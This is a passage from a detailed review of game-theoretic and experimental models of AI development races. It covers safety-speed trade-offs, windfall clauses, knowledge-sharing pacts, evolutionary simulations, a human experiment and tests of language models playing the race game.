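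Bova and colleagues found that firms have more reason to join when the race is more dangerous. With five firms instead of two, the limit on d rises from 0.42 to 0.67, which is higher than the enmity of 0.5, so firms would sign even if they would rather see a rival keep the money than donate it to the chosen causes. They warn against making the race more dangerous to encourage firms to sign, because the negotiations could fail.

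This assumes that firms sign before they know who is ahead. A leader that already knows its position can also benefit, and from a smaller pledge. If the gap is 0.2 and e = 0.5, a leader without a pledge would choose a safety level of 0.4 and expect a payoff of 0.4. If d is 0.3, a pledge of 68 percent lowers the effective enmity to 0.2, so the leader can be completely safe and its payoff rises to 0.80. When d is no higher than 0.5, some clause benefits every leader that would otherwise run a risk.

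Bova and colleagues conclude that firms would have no incentive to leave a clause in the middle of a race, which is too strong for a full pledge. In the table's example, a leader that keeps to the pledge gets a payoff of 0.70. Without the clause, a leader with a gap above 0.35 could have had a safety level above 0.7, and so a higher payoff. In races between two firms, the gap is this large 68 percent of the time, and the leader would then do better if the clause collapsed. But these are also the safest races. If the clause collapsed in all of them and survived in the rest, the overall risk of disaster would be about 2 percent, compared with 23 percent with no clause at all.

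Getting firms to sign and keep their promises is a separate problem. Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause should take effect only if every competitor signs, so that no firm gives up profits while a rival does not. Their analysis covers a single-winner race between firms, and they leave cross-border clauses involving other kinds of competitors to later research. The analysis also assumes that the winner pays. O'Keefe and colleagues worried that a firm with such a windfall might have the power to disrupt legal proceedings against it. Doubts about payment would weaken the clause from the start, because firms choose their safety levels before anyone has won. In the example, if firms expect the winner to honour a full pledge only half the time, they behave as if they had pledged half, and the risk of disaster is 14 percent instead of 0.

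## Luck, secrecy and unequal rivals in later race models

Two later models of races between states loosen the assumptions of *Racing to the Precipice*. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the weaker performer win by luck. Stafford and colleagues let states learn as the race goes on, so a state can wait to use a technology until it understands it better. Both models keep the trade-off between safety and speed and the risk of a disaster that harms every competitor, but they differ on whether a close race is the most dangerous kind.

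### When the better performer can lose

Emery-Xu and colleagues model two states, with the same payoffs, scores and range of capabilities (0 to µ) as the 2013 model. But the state with the higher score is no longer certain to win, because the chance of winning follows the logistic formula, with decisiveness m.

Suppose one state has a capability of 1.2 and a safety level of 0.7, and the other has 0.8 and 0.5. Subtracting safety from capability gives the first state a lead of 0.2. It wins 55 percent of the time when m is 1, 73 percent when m is 5 and 98 percent when m is 20. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low when researchers must search through many ideas to find one that works, and high when the new technology refines an old one. An earlier draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), applied this to AI. A lead in computing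 power should be decisive if progress comes from running known methods on more computing power, but luck matters more if nobody knows which methods will work.

When neither state knows any capability, both choose the same safety level:

s = µ / (2eR), where R = 1 − (2/(mµ)) × ln(2 / (1 + exp(−mµ)))

with a maximum of 1. R lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much a cut in safety improves a state's odds. As m grows without limit, R approaches 1 and the formula becomes the one from 2013 for two teams. In the main example, µ is 1.44 and e is 0.9. Both states are then completely safe until m reaches about 4.8. Their safety level is 0.84 when m is 20, and it never falls below 0.80. Luck protects them because a state that cuts corners pays the full price in danger but gets less in return.

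### What rivals do when they can see each other

Now let both states know both capabilities, and suppose first that they are exactly level. A cut of 0.01 in one state's safety raises its chance of winning by 0.01 × m/4. Each extra win is worth se more than a loss. The cut also makes the state's own technology more dangerous, which matters in the half of races that it wins. The gain equals the cost when sem/4 is one half, so

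s = 2/(me)

again with a maximum of 1. In 2013, level rivals that knew they were level abandoned all precautions if they had any enmity. Here they are completely safe if e is no higher than 2/m, which is 0.4 when m is 5 and 0.1 when m is 20.

For unequal rivals, the same reasoning gives two equations, which have no such simple formula as a solution but can be solved by computer. The table shows the results when e is 0.9.

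| Gap in capability | Leader's safety, m = 5 | Laggard's safety, m = 5 | Risk of disaster, m = 5 | Leader's safety, m = 20 | Laggard's safety, m = 20 | Risk of disaster, m = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 56% | 0.11 | 0.11 | 89% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 41% | 0.50 | 0.11 | 54% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 10% | 1.00 | 0.15 | 4% |

Emery-Xu and colleagues describe two opposing effects of making capabilities public. States that discover they are far apart compete less, and states that discover they are close cut their precautions sharply. The table shows both effects, but when m is 5, only the leader in an unequal race competes less. The laggard takes fewer precautions than it would in a level race, but the risk still falls because the leader takes more and usually wins. Luck can also add to the danger. With a gap of 1, the race is riskier at m = 5 than at m = 20 because the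 careless laggard wins more often.

### Is openness safer than secrecy?

If each state knows only its own capability, it never learns whether the race is close or settled. Weak states cut corners in the hope that their rival is weak too. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare the average risk in this case with the risk when capabilities are public. They conclude that public knowledge is safer when m is below about 6 and private knowledge is safer above that. The table shows their figures for one value of m on each side of that threshold, along with the case with no information and, in the last row, the results of the 2013 formulas.

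| Decisiveness | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 4 | 0% | 36% | 31% |
| m = 7 | 7% | 45% | 47% |
| No limit | 20% | 49% | 49% |

They attribute this to how strongly evenly matched rivals who can see each other respond to decisiveness, m. When m falls, a small cut in safety no longer decides the race, so these rivals quickly restore their precautions. A state that cannot see its rival changes its behaviour more slowly.

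The differences between the last two columns are small, and the switch depends on a questionable step in the mathematics. In the public case, the model adds luck after both states choose their precautions. In the private case, the proof in the 2022 draft adds luck to the rival's capability first, and the rival then chooses its precautions as if it knew the total, although a state cannot know in advance how lucky it will be. The 2023 article has the same formula for this case. If luck is added last in the private case too, a numerical solution gives a risk of about 24 percent when m is 4 and 39 percent when m is 7. Private knowledge is then safer than public knowledge on both sides of the supposed switch.

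Openness can still be safer elsewhere, as it was in the 2013 model for closely matched teams with moderate enmity. But this example does not support the advice that Emery-Xu and colleagues draw from it, that states should reveal their capabilities while research is early and uncertain. The effect of decisiveness is much firmer. Between m = 4 and m = 7, the risk rises by about 15 percentage points when capabilities are public, and by about as much in the corrected private case.

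Emery and colleagues conclude, surprisingly, that unpredictable progress in AI might be safer than steady progress, since it gives developers less reason to cut corners. They also point out that this argument is weakened by the model's assumption that everyone knows which precautions work. If progress is hard to predict, the results of safety research may be too.

### When the loser can also cause a disaster

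In the models described so far, only the winner's precautions affect the risk of disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that real projects often involve a series of risky tests. The United States, for example, failed to launch a satellite in December 1957 before succeeding two months later. If every test carries some danger, the loser may also cause a disaster during the race.

They therefore let overall safety be a weighted average, with a share w for the winner's safety level and 1 − w for the loser's. When neither state knows any capability, this multiplies the safety level in the earlier formula by

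w + (1 − w)(1 − e)

When w is 1, this equals 1 and nothing changes. When the two states count equally and e is 0.9, it is 0.55. With µ = 1.44 and m = 5, the safety level falls from 0.99 to 0.54 and the risk rises from 1 percent to 46 percent.

The states become careless because each now gets less of the benefit of its own caution. Half of that benefit goes to making a rival's victory safer, which a state with high enmity hardly values, but caution still reduces the state's chance of winning as much as before. Economists call this a public-good problem, since everyone gains from safety but each state would rather the other provided it.

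When capabilities are known, losers also tend to be the weaker states, which take fewer precautions. In the example with a gap of 0.5 and m = 5, counting both states equally would raise the risk from 41 to 48 percent even if neither changed its behaviour. Regulators who watch only the likely winner would miss this danger.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also let states differ in how much they mind a disaster. Even a state that minds strongly lowers its safety level when its rival cares less, because the rival will cut corners. They suggest that democracies are more cautious, since democracies try harder to avoid casualties in war, but this is weak evidence of how a government would run a secret laboratory.

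### Wait, play safe or gamble

In Stafford and colleagues' model, the race runs over many periods, and each state has one of three levels of knowledge, which its rival can see. In each period, a state can wait or deploy a version of the technology, which means building it and trying to use it to gain a lasting advantage. An attempt can win the race, cause a disaster or achieve nothing. If it achieves nothing, the race goes on to the next period, and each state may gain a level of knowledge by chance.

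The strongest version a state can build is also the one it understands least. A state at the first level has only this version. At the second level, it can also choose a weaker one that is less likely to cause a disaster. At the third level, it has mastered the technology and can win without danger. If the two states deploy versions of different strength, the stronger version goes first. The payoffs are 0 for winning, −e for losing safely and −1 for a disaster, with the same order and spacing as in the 2013 model.

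Suppose the laggard is at the first level, and its only version wins 30 percent of the time, causes a disaster 10 percent of the time and otherwise achieves nothing. A quarter of the attempts that end the race therefore end in disaster. If waiting would almost certainly let the leader win safely, the laggard expects to lose e, so it gambles if e is above about 0.25.

If the laggard's version wins only 5 percent of the time and is just as dangerous, two thirds of the attempts that end the race are disasters. The laggard then gives up, at least for now, unless e is above about 0.67. A laggard is therefore dangerous when it badly wants to avoid losing and has a reasonable chance of winning with what it already knows. Koubi's laggards responded to a breakthrough by spending more on research, but here a state cannot buy faster progress and can only act sooner.

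The leader may respond by taking more risks itself. If the laggard is about to deploy a dangerous version, winning also prevents the disaster the laggard might cause.

### Close races and uneven races

Catching up can make a frustrated laggard safer. With e = 0.4 in the same example, the laggard gambles. A state at the second level can build a version about as powerful as the laggard's but much better understood. This version wins 39 percent of the time and causes a disaster only 1 percent of the time. A stronger version wins 40 percent of the time but causes a disaster 10 percent of the time, so neither state finds it worthwhile. If knowledge grows too slowly to change much during the race, the total risk of disaster falls from 14 percent when one state is behind to 2.5 percent when both are at the second level.

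The reverse happens with different numbers, which Stafford and colleagues use for one of their graphs. Enmity is 0.3, and each state has a 25 percent chance of gaining a level of knowledge in each period. The safer version at the second level wins 45 percent of the time and causes a disaster 5 percent of the time. If the strongest version at either level causes a disaster 18 percent of the time, it wins 77 percent of the time at the second level and 32 percent at the first.

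Here the laggard waits and the leader uses the safer version. But if the laggard catches up, both deploy their strongest versions, because each wants to act first. The total risk is 9 percent if the race starts with one state ahead and 19 percent if it starts level. Level states behave differently in the two examples largely because the stronger, more dangerous version hardly improves the odds of winning in the first example but greatly improves them in the second.

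Stafford and colleagues prove a more precise result for races in which the safer version carries very little risk, the stronger version carries moderate risk, and knowledge grows either very slowly or very quickly. The result depends on enmity multiplied by the chance that an attempt with the weaker technology ends the race, whether in victory or disaster. An uneven race is more dangerous when this product is high, and a level race is more dangerous when it is lower. If the product is no more than twice the safer version's chance of disaster, both states wait until they have mastered the technology, and there is no risk.

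The last condition arises because a level state that waits has an even chance of losing, so it expects to lose e/2. In the first example, the safer version causes a disaster in one of every 40 attempts that end the race, so states with enmity of 0.05 or less prefer to wait.

Stafford and colleagues advise against taking these results as a direct reason for other countries to help a laggard catch up, or to help a leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Helping a hopeless laggard become capable could make it start gambling. They prefer measures that reduce enmity, because lower enmity never raises the risk in their model.

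The model also assumes that a state that reaches the third level can win without danger. When Stafford and colleagues removed this safe level, they got broadly similar results. The main results also held when a disaster harmed only the state that caused it, and when three states competed. But the model assumes that states always know each other's level of knowledge and pay nothing for research. Where several equilibria exist, Stafford and colleagues report the one with the lowest risk, so real states that fail to coordinate could face a higher risk.

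### How a safer technology can raise the risk

People sometimes respond to a safety improvement by taking more risks, as when a driver with better brakes drives faster. This is called risk compensation. In Stafford and colleagues' model, it can outweigh the benefit of the improvement.

The table uses the second example again, with one state starting ahead, and varies only how often the strongest versions cause a disaster. Those versions win more often when they cause disasters less often.

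| Chance that one attempt with the strongest version causes a disaster | What the states do | Total risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Both wait; if the laggard catches up, both use the safer version | 4% |
| 18% | The leader uses the safer version and the laggard waits; if it catches up, both use the strongest | 9% |
| 16% | Both use their strongest versions from the start | 17% |
| 10% | The same | 11% |
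| 6% | The same | 6% |

Suppose safety researchers reduce the danger of an attempt from 25 to 16 percent. If the states did not change their behaviour, nobody would be worse off. But both states now find the strongest version safe enough to try, and the total risk rises from 4 to 17 percent. As the danger of an attempt falls, the states change their behaviour at about 20 percent and again at about 17 percent.

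The effect ends below 17 percent. Both states already use their strongest versions whenever they can, so further improvements can't encourage more recklessness, and each one reduces the total risk. But in this example, the total risk even at 6 percent is higher than it was at 25 percent, when the technology was too dangerous to use.

Risk compensation stops at a higher level of danger when rivals are more hostile. If enmity is 0.6 instead of 0.3 and the other numbers stay the same, the laggard will gamble if the danger of an attempt is below about 30 percent. Reducing the danger from 25 to 16 percent then lowers the total risk, because the states would have used the more dangerous version anyway. Safety research is therefore most likely to increase the total risk when the danger is still deterring the rivals.

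Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes delay sharing a small safety improvement until they can offer a large one. In their example, a small improvement might lead major powers to deploy fully autonomous weapons that seem safe enough but are still far from safe. Researchers could also make the less powerful version safer, so that states have less reason to choose the more powerful one.

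The first piece of advice would be hard to follow in practice, because a researcher would have to know how dangerous the technology is, how dangerous rival governments think it is, and how much danger they will accept. The model also includes only a few versions of the technology, so behaviour changes in sudden jumps. With a continuous range of versions, states might respond to each improvement more gradually, but their response could still cancel part of its benefit.

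### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader might avoid the race by giving the laggard a reason to stay out. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a pact in which the leader shares some of its older discoveries as long as the laggard does no research of its own. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building weapons.

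In their model, discoveries bring smaller benefits on the way to a decisive breakthrough, which they call transformative AI. Research can also cause accidents that harm both states. Under the pact, each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the pact, both return to what they would do without it, which may be to race to the end.

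A laggard that is close behind may refuse the pact because it has a good chance of winning, while a leader that is far ahead may refuse to share because it has little to fear from a race. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, both accept only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. With a gap of one, the laggard would rather race, and with a gap of three or more, the leader would.

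Higher stakes can make agreement easier. In this example, if losing the race does less harm, the leader doesn't fear losing enough to share anything, however large or small its lead. But when smaller discoveries bring little benefit, a pact may be unnecessary, because a laggard that is far enough behind gives up on its own.

A leader can also pay the laggard to stay out of the race, but the gap between them then grows. Eventually the laggard is too far behind to threaten a race, and the leader can stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will start racing before it happens, and a leader that expects this response will stop paying even earlier, so the agreement can collapse at the start. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to return to the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep its promise. Payments do work in some cases, including some where sharing knowledge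 does not.

Stafford and Trager found that the pact can survive without reliable inspection. Even when the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research, cheating is not worth the expense if accidents would do great harm or the final breakthrough is far away. In other cases, the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered, so the leader must hand over one discovery at fixed intervals. A run of bad luck can then end the pact, because the laggard cannot tell a leader with nothing new to share from one that is cheating.

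Their historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the UN General Assembly approved in 1968. The first American and Soviet drafts dealt only with stopping the spread of weapons. Other countries objected to giving up weapons without getting anything in return, and the final treaty promised them access to peaceful nuclear technology. About 40 countries have been able to build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them.

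The treaty shows that states will sign such a bargain, but its effect is harder to establish. Stafford and Trager cite evidence both that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons and that members of the treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme. Alliances also protected many countries that might otherwise have wanted a bomb. In addition, the nuclear powers already had the weapons they asked others to forgo, whereas the technology in the model does not exist yet.

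### The historical cases

Emery-Xu and colleagues and Stafford and colleagues both introduce their race models with the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations made this look very unlikely, but some worry remained until the first test, in July 1945. Both papers attribute the decision to go ahead partly to fear of a German bomb.

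The case shows that a government may accept a small chance of a shared disaster to get a weapon. It is weaker evidence that competition was the reason, because Germany had surrendered two months before the test. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention in a note that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany's defeat had become apparent. If the race had been the main cause, the project should have become more careful once Germany was no longer a rival. Momentum or the continuing war with Japan could explain why it did not.

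Emery-Xu and colleagues also use the project to illustrate decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 scientists could forecast how long the work would take, and the United States was spending far more on it and keeping its results secret. This fits a rise in m. But the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, which would have been reason enough for the added spending and secrecy.

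The Soviet biological weapons programme fits even less well. Its secrecy resembles the case of private capabilities, and the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in 1979, which Emery-Xu and colleagues date to 1982, shows that such work can kill people by accident. But the victims were Soviet citizens, so the rivals did not share the disaster, and the United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969. Soviet scientists may have believed they were in a race, but the accident is not evidence that they would have been more careful without one.

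Emery-Xu and colleagues go on to sort four other cases by whether capabilities were public and whether the gap was large.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Private capabilities | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | Long-range missiles in the 1950s: high risk |
| Public capabilities | The space race: high risk | Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

All four cases fit the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations, and the fit depends on how one describes each case. In the missile race, the United States believed it was far behind and built quickly. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues have given two accounts of Soviet thinking. In their preprint of August 2023, the Soviet Union builds slowly because it knows it is ahead. The published article presents Soviet boasting as an attempt to make the Americans give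 up.

The risk in the table also differs from the risk in the model. Building a thousand missiles may make war more likely or more destructive, but it does not show that engineers skipped precautions to build them sooner. A historical test would need a record of precautions on both sides, before and after each government learned where its rival stood. None of these cases provides that record, so they show why someone might want such a model, but not that its predictions are right.

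## Repeated AI races: simulated developers, human players and language models

A simulated race can provide a record of the precautions taken, which the historical cases lack. In *To regulate or not*, The Anh Han and three co-authors simulated 100 AI developers that repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe work and copy strategies with high payoffs. Later experiments put paid volunteers and language models in almost the same race.

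### Developers that copy success

Two developers race through W rounds of work towards a prize. In each round, each chooses SAFE or UNSAFE. Safe work costs 1 a round and goes at speed 1. Unsafe work avoids the cost and goes at speed v, so a developer that always chooses it finishes in W/v rounds. The two also share a market worth 4 a round in proportion to their speeds. When v is 1.5, an unsafe developer earns 2.4 a round against a safe one, which earns 1.6 and keeps 0.6 after paying for its precautions. Two safe developers keep 1 each, and two unsafe ones keep 2.

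The first developer to finish wins a prize of 10,000, and developers that finish together split it. Outsiders may discover unsafe work, and the developer then earns nothing from the market that round. Unsafe work may also cause a setback that destroys everything the developer has earned. The chance of a setback is p for a developer that is always unsafe and p/2 for one that is unsafe half the time.

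Some developers are always safe and some are always unsafe. Others are conditionally safe, starting safe and then copying what their rival did in the previous round. From time to time, a developer compares its average payoff per round with another's and may copy the other's strategy. The logistic formula gives the probability of copying, with the other developer's advantage as the lead and β in place of m. A higher β means that payoff differences influence copying more strongly. When β is 0.1, a developer has a 73 percent chance of copying one that earns 10 more a round, and a 27 percent chance of copying one that earns 10 less. Developers also occasionally try a strategy at random, but they never work out which one is best. Researchers use this approach, called evolutionary game theory, to find which behaviour spreads through a population, whether or not anyone would choose it after careful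 thought.

### When unsafe work spreads

Suppose the race is short, with W at 100, so that the prize matters far more than the market. If all developers are safe, each pair splits the prize after 100 rounds. If all are unsafe, they split it v times as fast but keep it only with probability 1 − p. Developers are therefore better off if everyone is safe when 1 exceeds v(1 − p), which means

p > 1 − 1/v

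Whether safety spreads is a separate matter. In a population that is half safe and half unsafe, a safe developer gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one, an average of one quarter. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, an average of three quarters. It also finishes v times as fast, and keeps its winnings with probability 1 − p. Safe developers earn more only if

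p > 1 − 1/(3v)

With v at 1.5, the two limits are 33 and 78 percent.

| Chance of a setback | What spreads | What pays developers more if all do it | Effect of enforcing safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe work | Unsafe work | Costs them more than it gains |
| 33% to 78% | Unsafe work | Safe work | Makes them better off |
| Above 78% | Safe work | Safe work | Changes little |

The upper limit rises from 78 to 94 percent when each race has five developers instead of two, because a single careless developer can take the prize from all the careful ones. Conditional safety doesn't help in a short race, because by the time a conditionally safe developer responds, its rival is already ahead and will win.

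In a very long race, with W at a million, the prize hardly matters and one bad round does little harm. If nobody discovers unsafe work, conditionally safe developers have the advantage over unsafe ones when p is above 25 percent, although developers would earn more if all were unsafe whenever p is below 50 percent. Developers may therefore be too cautious, and monitoring can make this worse. If outsiders discover unsafe work half the time, always-safe developers have the advantage even when p is 0 and developers would earn 50 percent more if all were unsafe. In a short race, discovery makes little difference, because a developer who is caught loses market income but not the prize.

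These results led to a different proposal for regulation. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) suggests letting developers choose whether to promise to work safely, and punishing only those that break the promise. According to *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), this greatly reduces unsafe work in the middle region of the table while leaving developers free to move fast when the risk is low. Punishing all unsafe work, by contrast, also suppresses unsafe work that carries little risk.

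The case against regulating low-risk races depends heavily on how the model counts payoffs. It averages them over the rounds played, so developers that finish 1.5 times as fast earn 1.5 times as much, as if another equally valuable race always followed. If there is only one prize and winning it sooner adds no value, the only effect of everyone working unsafely is to add a chance of losing it. The low-risk region then almost disappears, and unsafe work spreads whenever p is below about 67 percent, nearly always leaving developers worse off. The model's measure of social welfare also includes only developers' payoffs, so it ignores harm to anyone else. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticizes existing models more broadly for concentrating on winner-takes-all races and leaving out the social context of AI development.

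### Developers with many rivals

In the original model, any developer can race any other. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues instead placed developers on networks, where each one races and copies only its neighbours. They included only the always-safe and always-unsafe strategies. Giving each developer four neighbours on a grid barely changed the results. But when a few developers had many rivals and most had only a few, unsafe work became much less common in the middle region of the short race.

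Well-connected developers, or hubs, tended to be safe in short races, and others copied them. When Cimpeanu and colleagues made some of the largest hubs permanently safe, safety spread further. In long races, making just the largest hub in a population of 1,000 permanently safe usually made everyone safe. This happened even when developers would have gained more from unsafe work, so a regulator that targeted hubs could also suppress useful innovation.

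The effect of hubs depends on adding up a developer's payoffs from all its races. A developer with 50 rivals can then look far more successful than one with 2, even if it earns less in each race. When the researchers divided each total by the number of rivals, the networks behaved much like the original population. A regulator could not tell whether hubs would calm a real race without knowing whether firms imitate the largest competitor or the one with the best return per project.

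### People in the race

Human players do not necessarily copy success as the simulated developers do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers. Of these, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. Each person played a company in a race against one other person.

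A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. Each round's payoffs were the same as in the simulation when v is 1.5 and nobody discovers unsafe work. The race had a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, for an average of nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. Only a winning or tied player could then suffer a setback, which wiped out all its earnings from the race. The maximum risk of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent for a player that had always chosen the unsafe option, and the risk was proportionately lower for one that had sometimes chosen the safe option.

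If players can only be always safe or always unsafe, their average earnings in points are as follows.

| Choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 59.0 | 59.0 | 59.0 |
| Unsafe against a safe rival | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Both unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Safe against an unsafe rival | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

Without setbacks, an unsafe player would earn 121.6 against a safe rival and 68 against an unsafe one. A maximum risk of r reduces these payoffs to 121.6(1 − r) and 68(1 − r). Everyone playing safe is an equilibrium if 121.6(1 − r) is at most 59, the payoff for playing safe against a safe rival, which requires r to be at least about 0.52. Everyone playing unsafe is an equilibrium if 68(1 − r) is at least 5.4, the payoff for playing safe against an unsafe rival, which requires r to be at most about 0.92. All-unsafe is therefore the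 only equilibrium below 0.52, and all-safe is the only one above 0.92. Between these limits both are equilibria, as in the stag hunt.

Two safe players earn more than two unsafe ones when r is above about 0.13. The game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma when r is between 0.13 and 0.52, a range the experiment did not test. But if a player is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival, playing unsafe earns more than playing safe until r reaches about 0.66. So if people imitated successful players, unsafe play should have been common when r was 0.6 and rare when it was 0.9.

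Allowing players to respond to each other changes the equilibria. A player who is unsafe once and then copies an always-safe rival wins by half a step at little risk, so everyone always playing safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. An evolutionary model with two copying strategies, one that starts safe and one that starts unsafe, still predicts a sharp drop in unsafe play at high risk. When success strongly attracts imitators, the model predicts 99 percent unsafe play at a maximum risk of 10 percent, 98 percent at 60 and 2 percent at 90.

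People behaved quite differently, making unsafe choices 64 percent of the time at the lowest risk level and 56 percent of the time at the other two. Before collecting data, the researchers publicly committed to testing whether people would make safe choices more often at 90 percent risk than at 60 percent, and whether their taste for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, would predict their play. They found neither effect. The evolutionary model matched the results only when imitation was weak and random changes of strategy were common.

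The difference between the lowest risk level and the others is also uncertain. It was statistically significant in a direct comparison, but not after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, nationality and willingness to take risks. They added the 10 percent risk level after seeing the first results, and 69 percent of its players were from South Africa, compared with 23 percent at the 60 percent level and 43 percent at the 90 percent level.

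#### The effect of being behind

The researchers then looked for patterns they had not planned to test. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. In a simple version of their analysis, an unsafe move by the rival was associated with a higher chance of an unsafe choice, equivalent to a rise from 50 percent to about 70 percent.

The effect in the paper's title was weaker. When both players had just been safe, being a full step behind was associated with an increase in the chance of unsafe play from 50 to about 57 percent. This was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in two others (p = 0.113 and p = 0.064). When a player had just been unsafe and its rival safe, the estimate was reversed, and players were more likely to be unsafe again if they were ahead.

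In Stafford and colleagues' model, laggards gamble because they might still win. Players who fell behind in this experiment had another reason to be unsafe. Only winners could suffer a setback, so players who expected to lose could earn more each round by being unsafe, at almost no risk. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people respond to a rival's last move than that fear of losing makes them reckless.

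### Language models in the race

Language models would be a cheaper substitute for human players in such experiments if the models played as people do. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) tested seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the same two-player race, with each model playing against copies of itself.

In the first five rounds, people made unsafe choices 56 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 percent for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4-nano was close to people at 54 percent, and the three Gemini models from Google ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

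People also varied much more than most of the models. A computer program that groups similar sequences of play found 11 common patterns, and people played all of them. GPT-5-nano played one of three patterns 95 percent of the time, and Claude Opus 5 played only two. More than half of GPT-5.4-nano's games fitted no common pattern.

The language models also differed in what influenced their choices. Pham and colleagues trained a separate statistical model for each kind of player to predict its next choice. The rival's previous move carried 48 percent of the predictive weight for people and 51 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, but only 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Opus 5 nearly always chose the unsafe option at the lowest risk level and almost never at the highest, while people's choices did not change so sharply.

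A close match in the average rate of unsafe play can therefore be misleading. Suppose a government wants to know whether developers would be more careful if they could see that their rivals were being careful. GPT-5.4-nano plays unsafely almost as often as people do, but hardly responds to its rival's last move, so an experiment that used it in place of people would probably underestimate the effect. Claude Sonnet 5 responds to its rival much as people do, but plays unsafely less than half as often.

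Instructions can also outweigh the game's incentives. When the researchers told models what kind of executive they represented, changing the description from the most cautious to the most risk-loving raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. Human players' taste for risk, measured before the race, was almost unrelated to how they played. A researcher could therefore match the human average by adjusting a model's instructions, but this would not make the model respond to the race for the same reasons as people do.

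#### More companies

Pham and colleagues also extended the game to three, four and five companies, using only the two OpenAI models. In this version, the market payoffs depended on how many companies were safe, and companies tied for first place split the prize. The researchers ran ten races for each model at each combination of risk level and group size.

| Companies | GPT-5-nano: unsafe choices | GPT-5.4-nano: unsafe choices |
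|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 84% |
| 4 | 27% | 87% |
| 5 | 22% | 84% |

Neither model became steadily less safe as the number of companies rose. This does not refute the prediction that more competitors favour unsafe work, because that prediction assumes a population whose members imitate successful players, and here each of the two models repeatedly played copies of itself. Adding companies also changed the market payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so the number of rivals may not be the only cause of the differences.

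Being behind had no consistent effect either. Without a description of its executive, GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 20 percent of the time when leading or tied for the lead, and 33 percent when last. With a risk-loving description, it made them 63 percent of the time when leading and 50 percent when last. This reversal may have occurred because unsafe companies move faster and so are more likely to lead.

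#### Whether the models understand the game

A model can give a valid answer every time without keeping track of the race. The researchers tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move would change the race only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time.

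The researchers also replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q, and varied the story about what the companies were doing. Changing the story shifted Qwen's play by as much as 34 percentage points when P meant safe, but made no difference when Q meant safe. Larger models might do much better, but without the same test, nobody can tell whether their choices reflect the payoffs or the wording. For now, language models are useful for finding confusing instructions and rehearsing an experiment, but not for estimating what people would do in it.

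### Small private losses and shared disasters

A winner who suffered a setback in the human experiment lost a prize of about £2 and a small additional sum. Studies of the Prisoner's Dilemma give some reason to think people would cooperate less if more were at stake. *Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2012) found that contestants on the game show *Golden Balls* cooperated less when playing for larger sums. *Moral Bargain Hunters Purchase Moral Righteousness When it is Cheap* (Yamagishi, Li and colleagues, 2016) found the same when each person played for several different amounts, although most earlier studies had found no strong effect.

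These results do not carry over directly to an AI race, because betraying a partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma carries no risk of a setback. In the race, a larger prize makes winning more tempting but also gives the winner more to lose, so raising the stakes could make people either more reckless or more careful.

A bigger problem is that losers cannot suffer a setback. Suppose the maximum risk is 90 percent and a player's opponent is always unsafe. If the player is also unsafe from the start, the two tie and the player earns 6.8 points on average. If the player is instead safe in the first round and unsafe afterwards, it finishes half a step behind, avoids the setback and keeps 16.6 points on average, so it does better by losing on purpose. If the winner's setback also destroyed the loser's earnings, the 16.6 would fall to 1.7.

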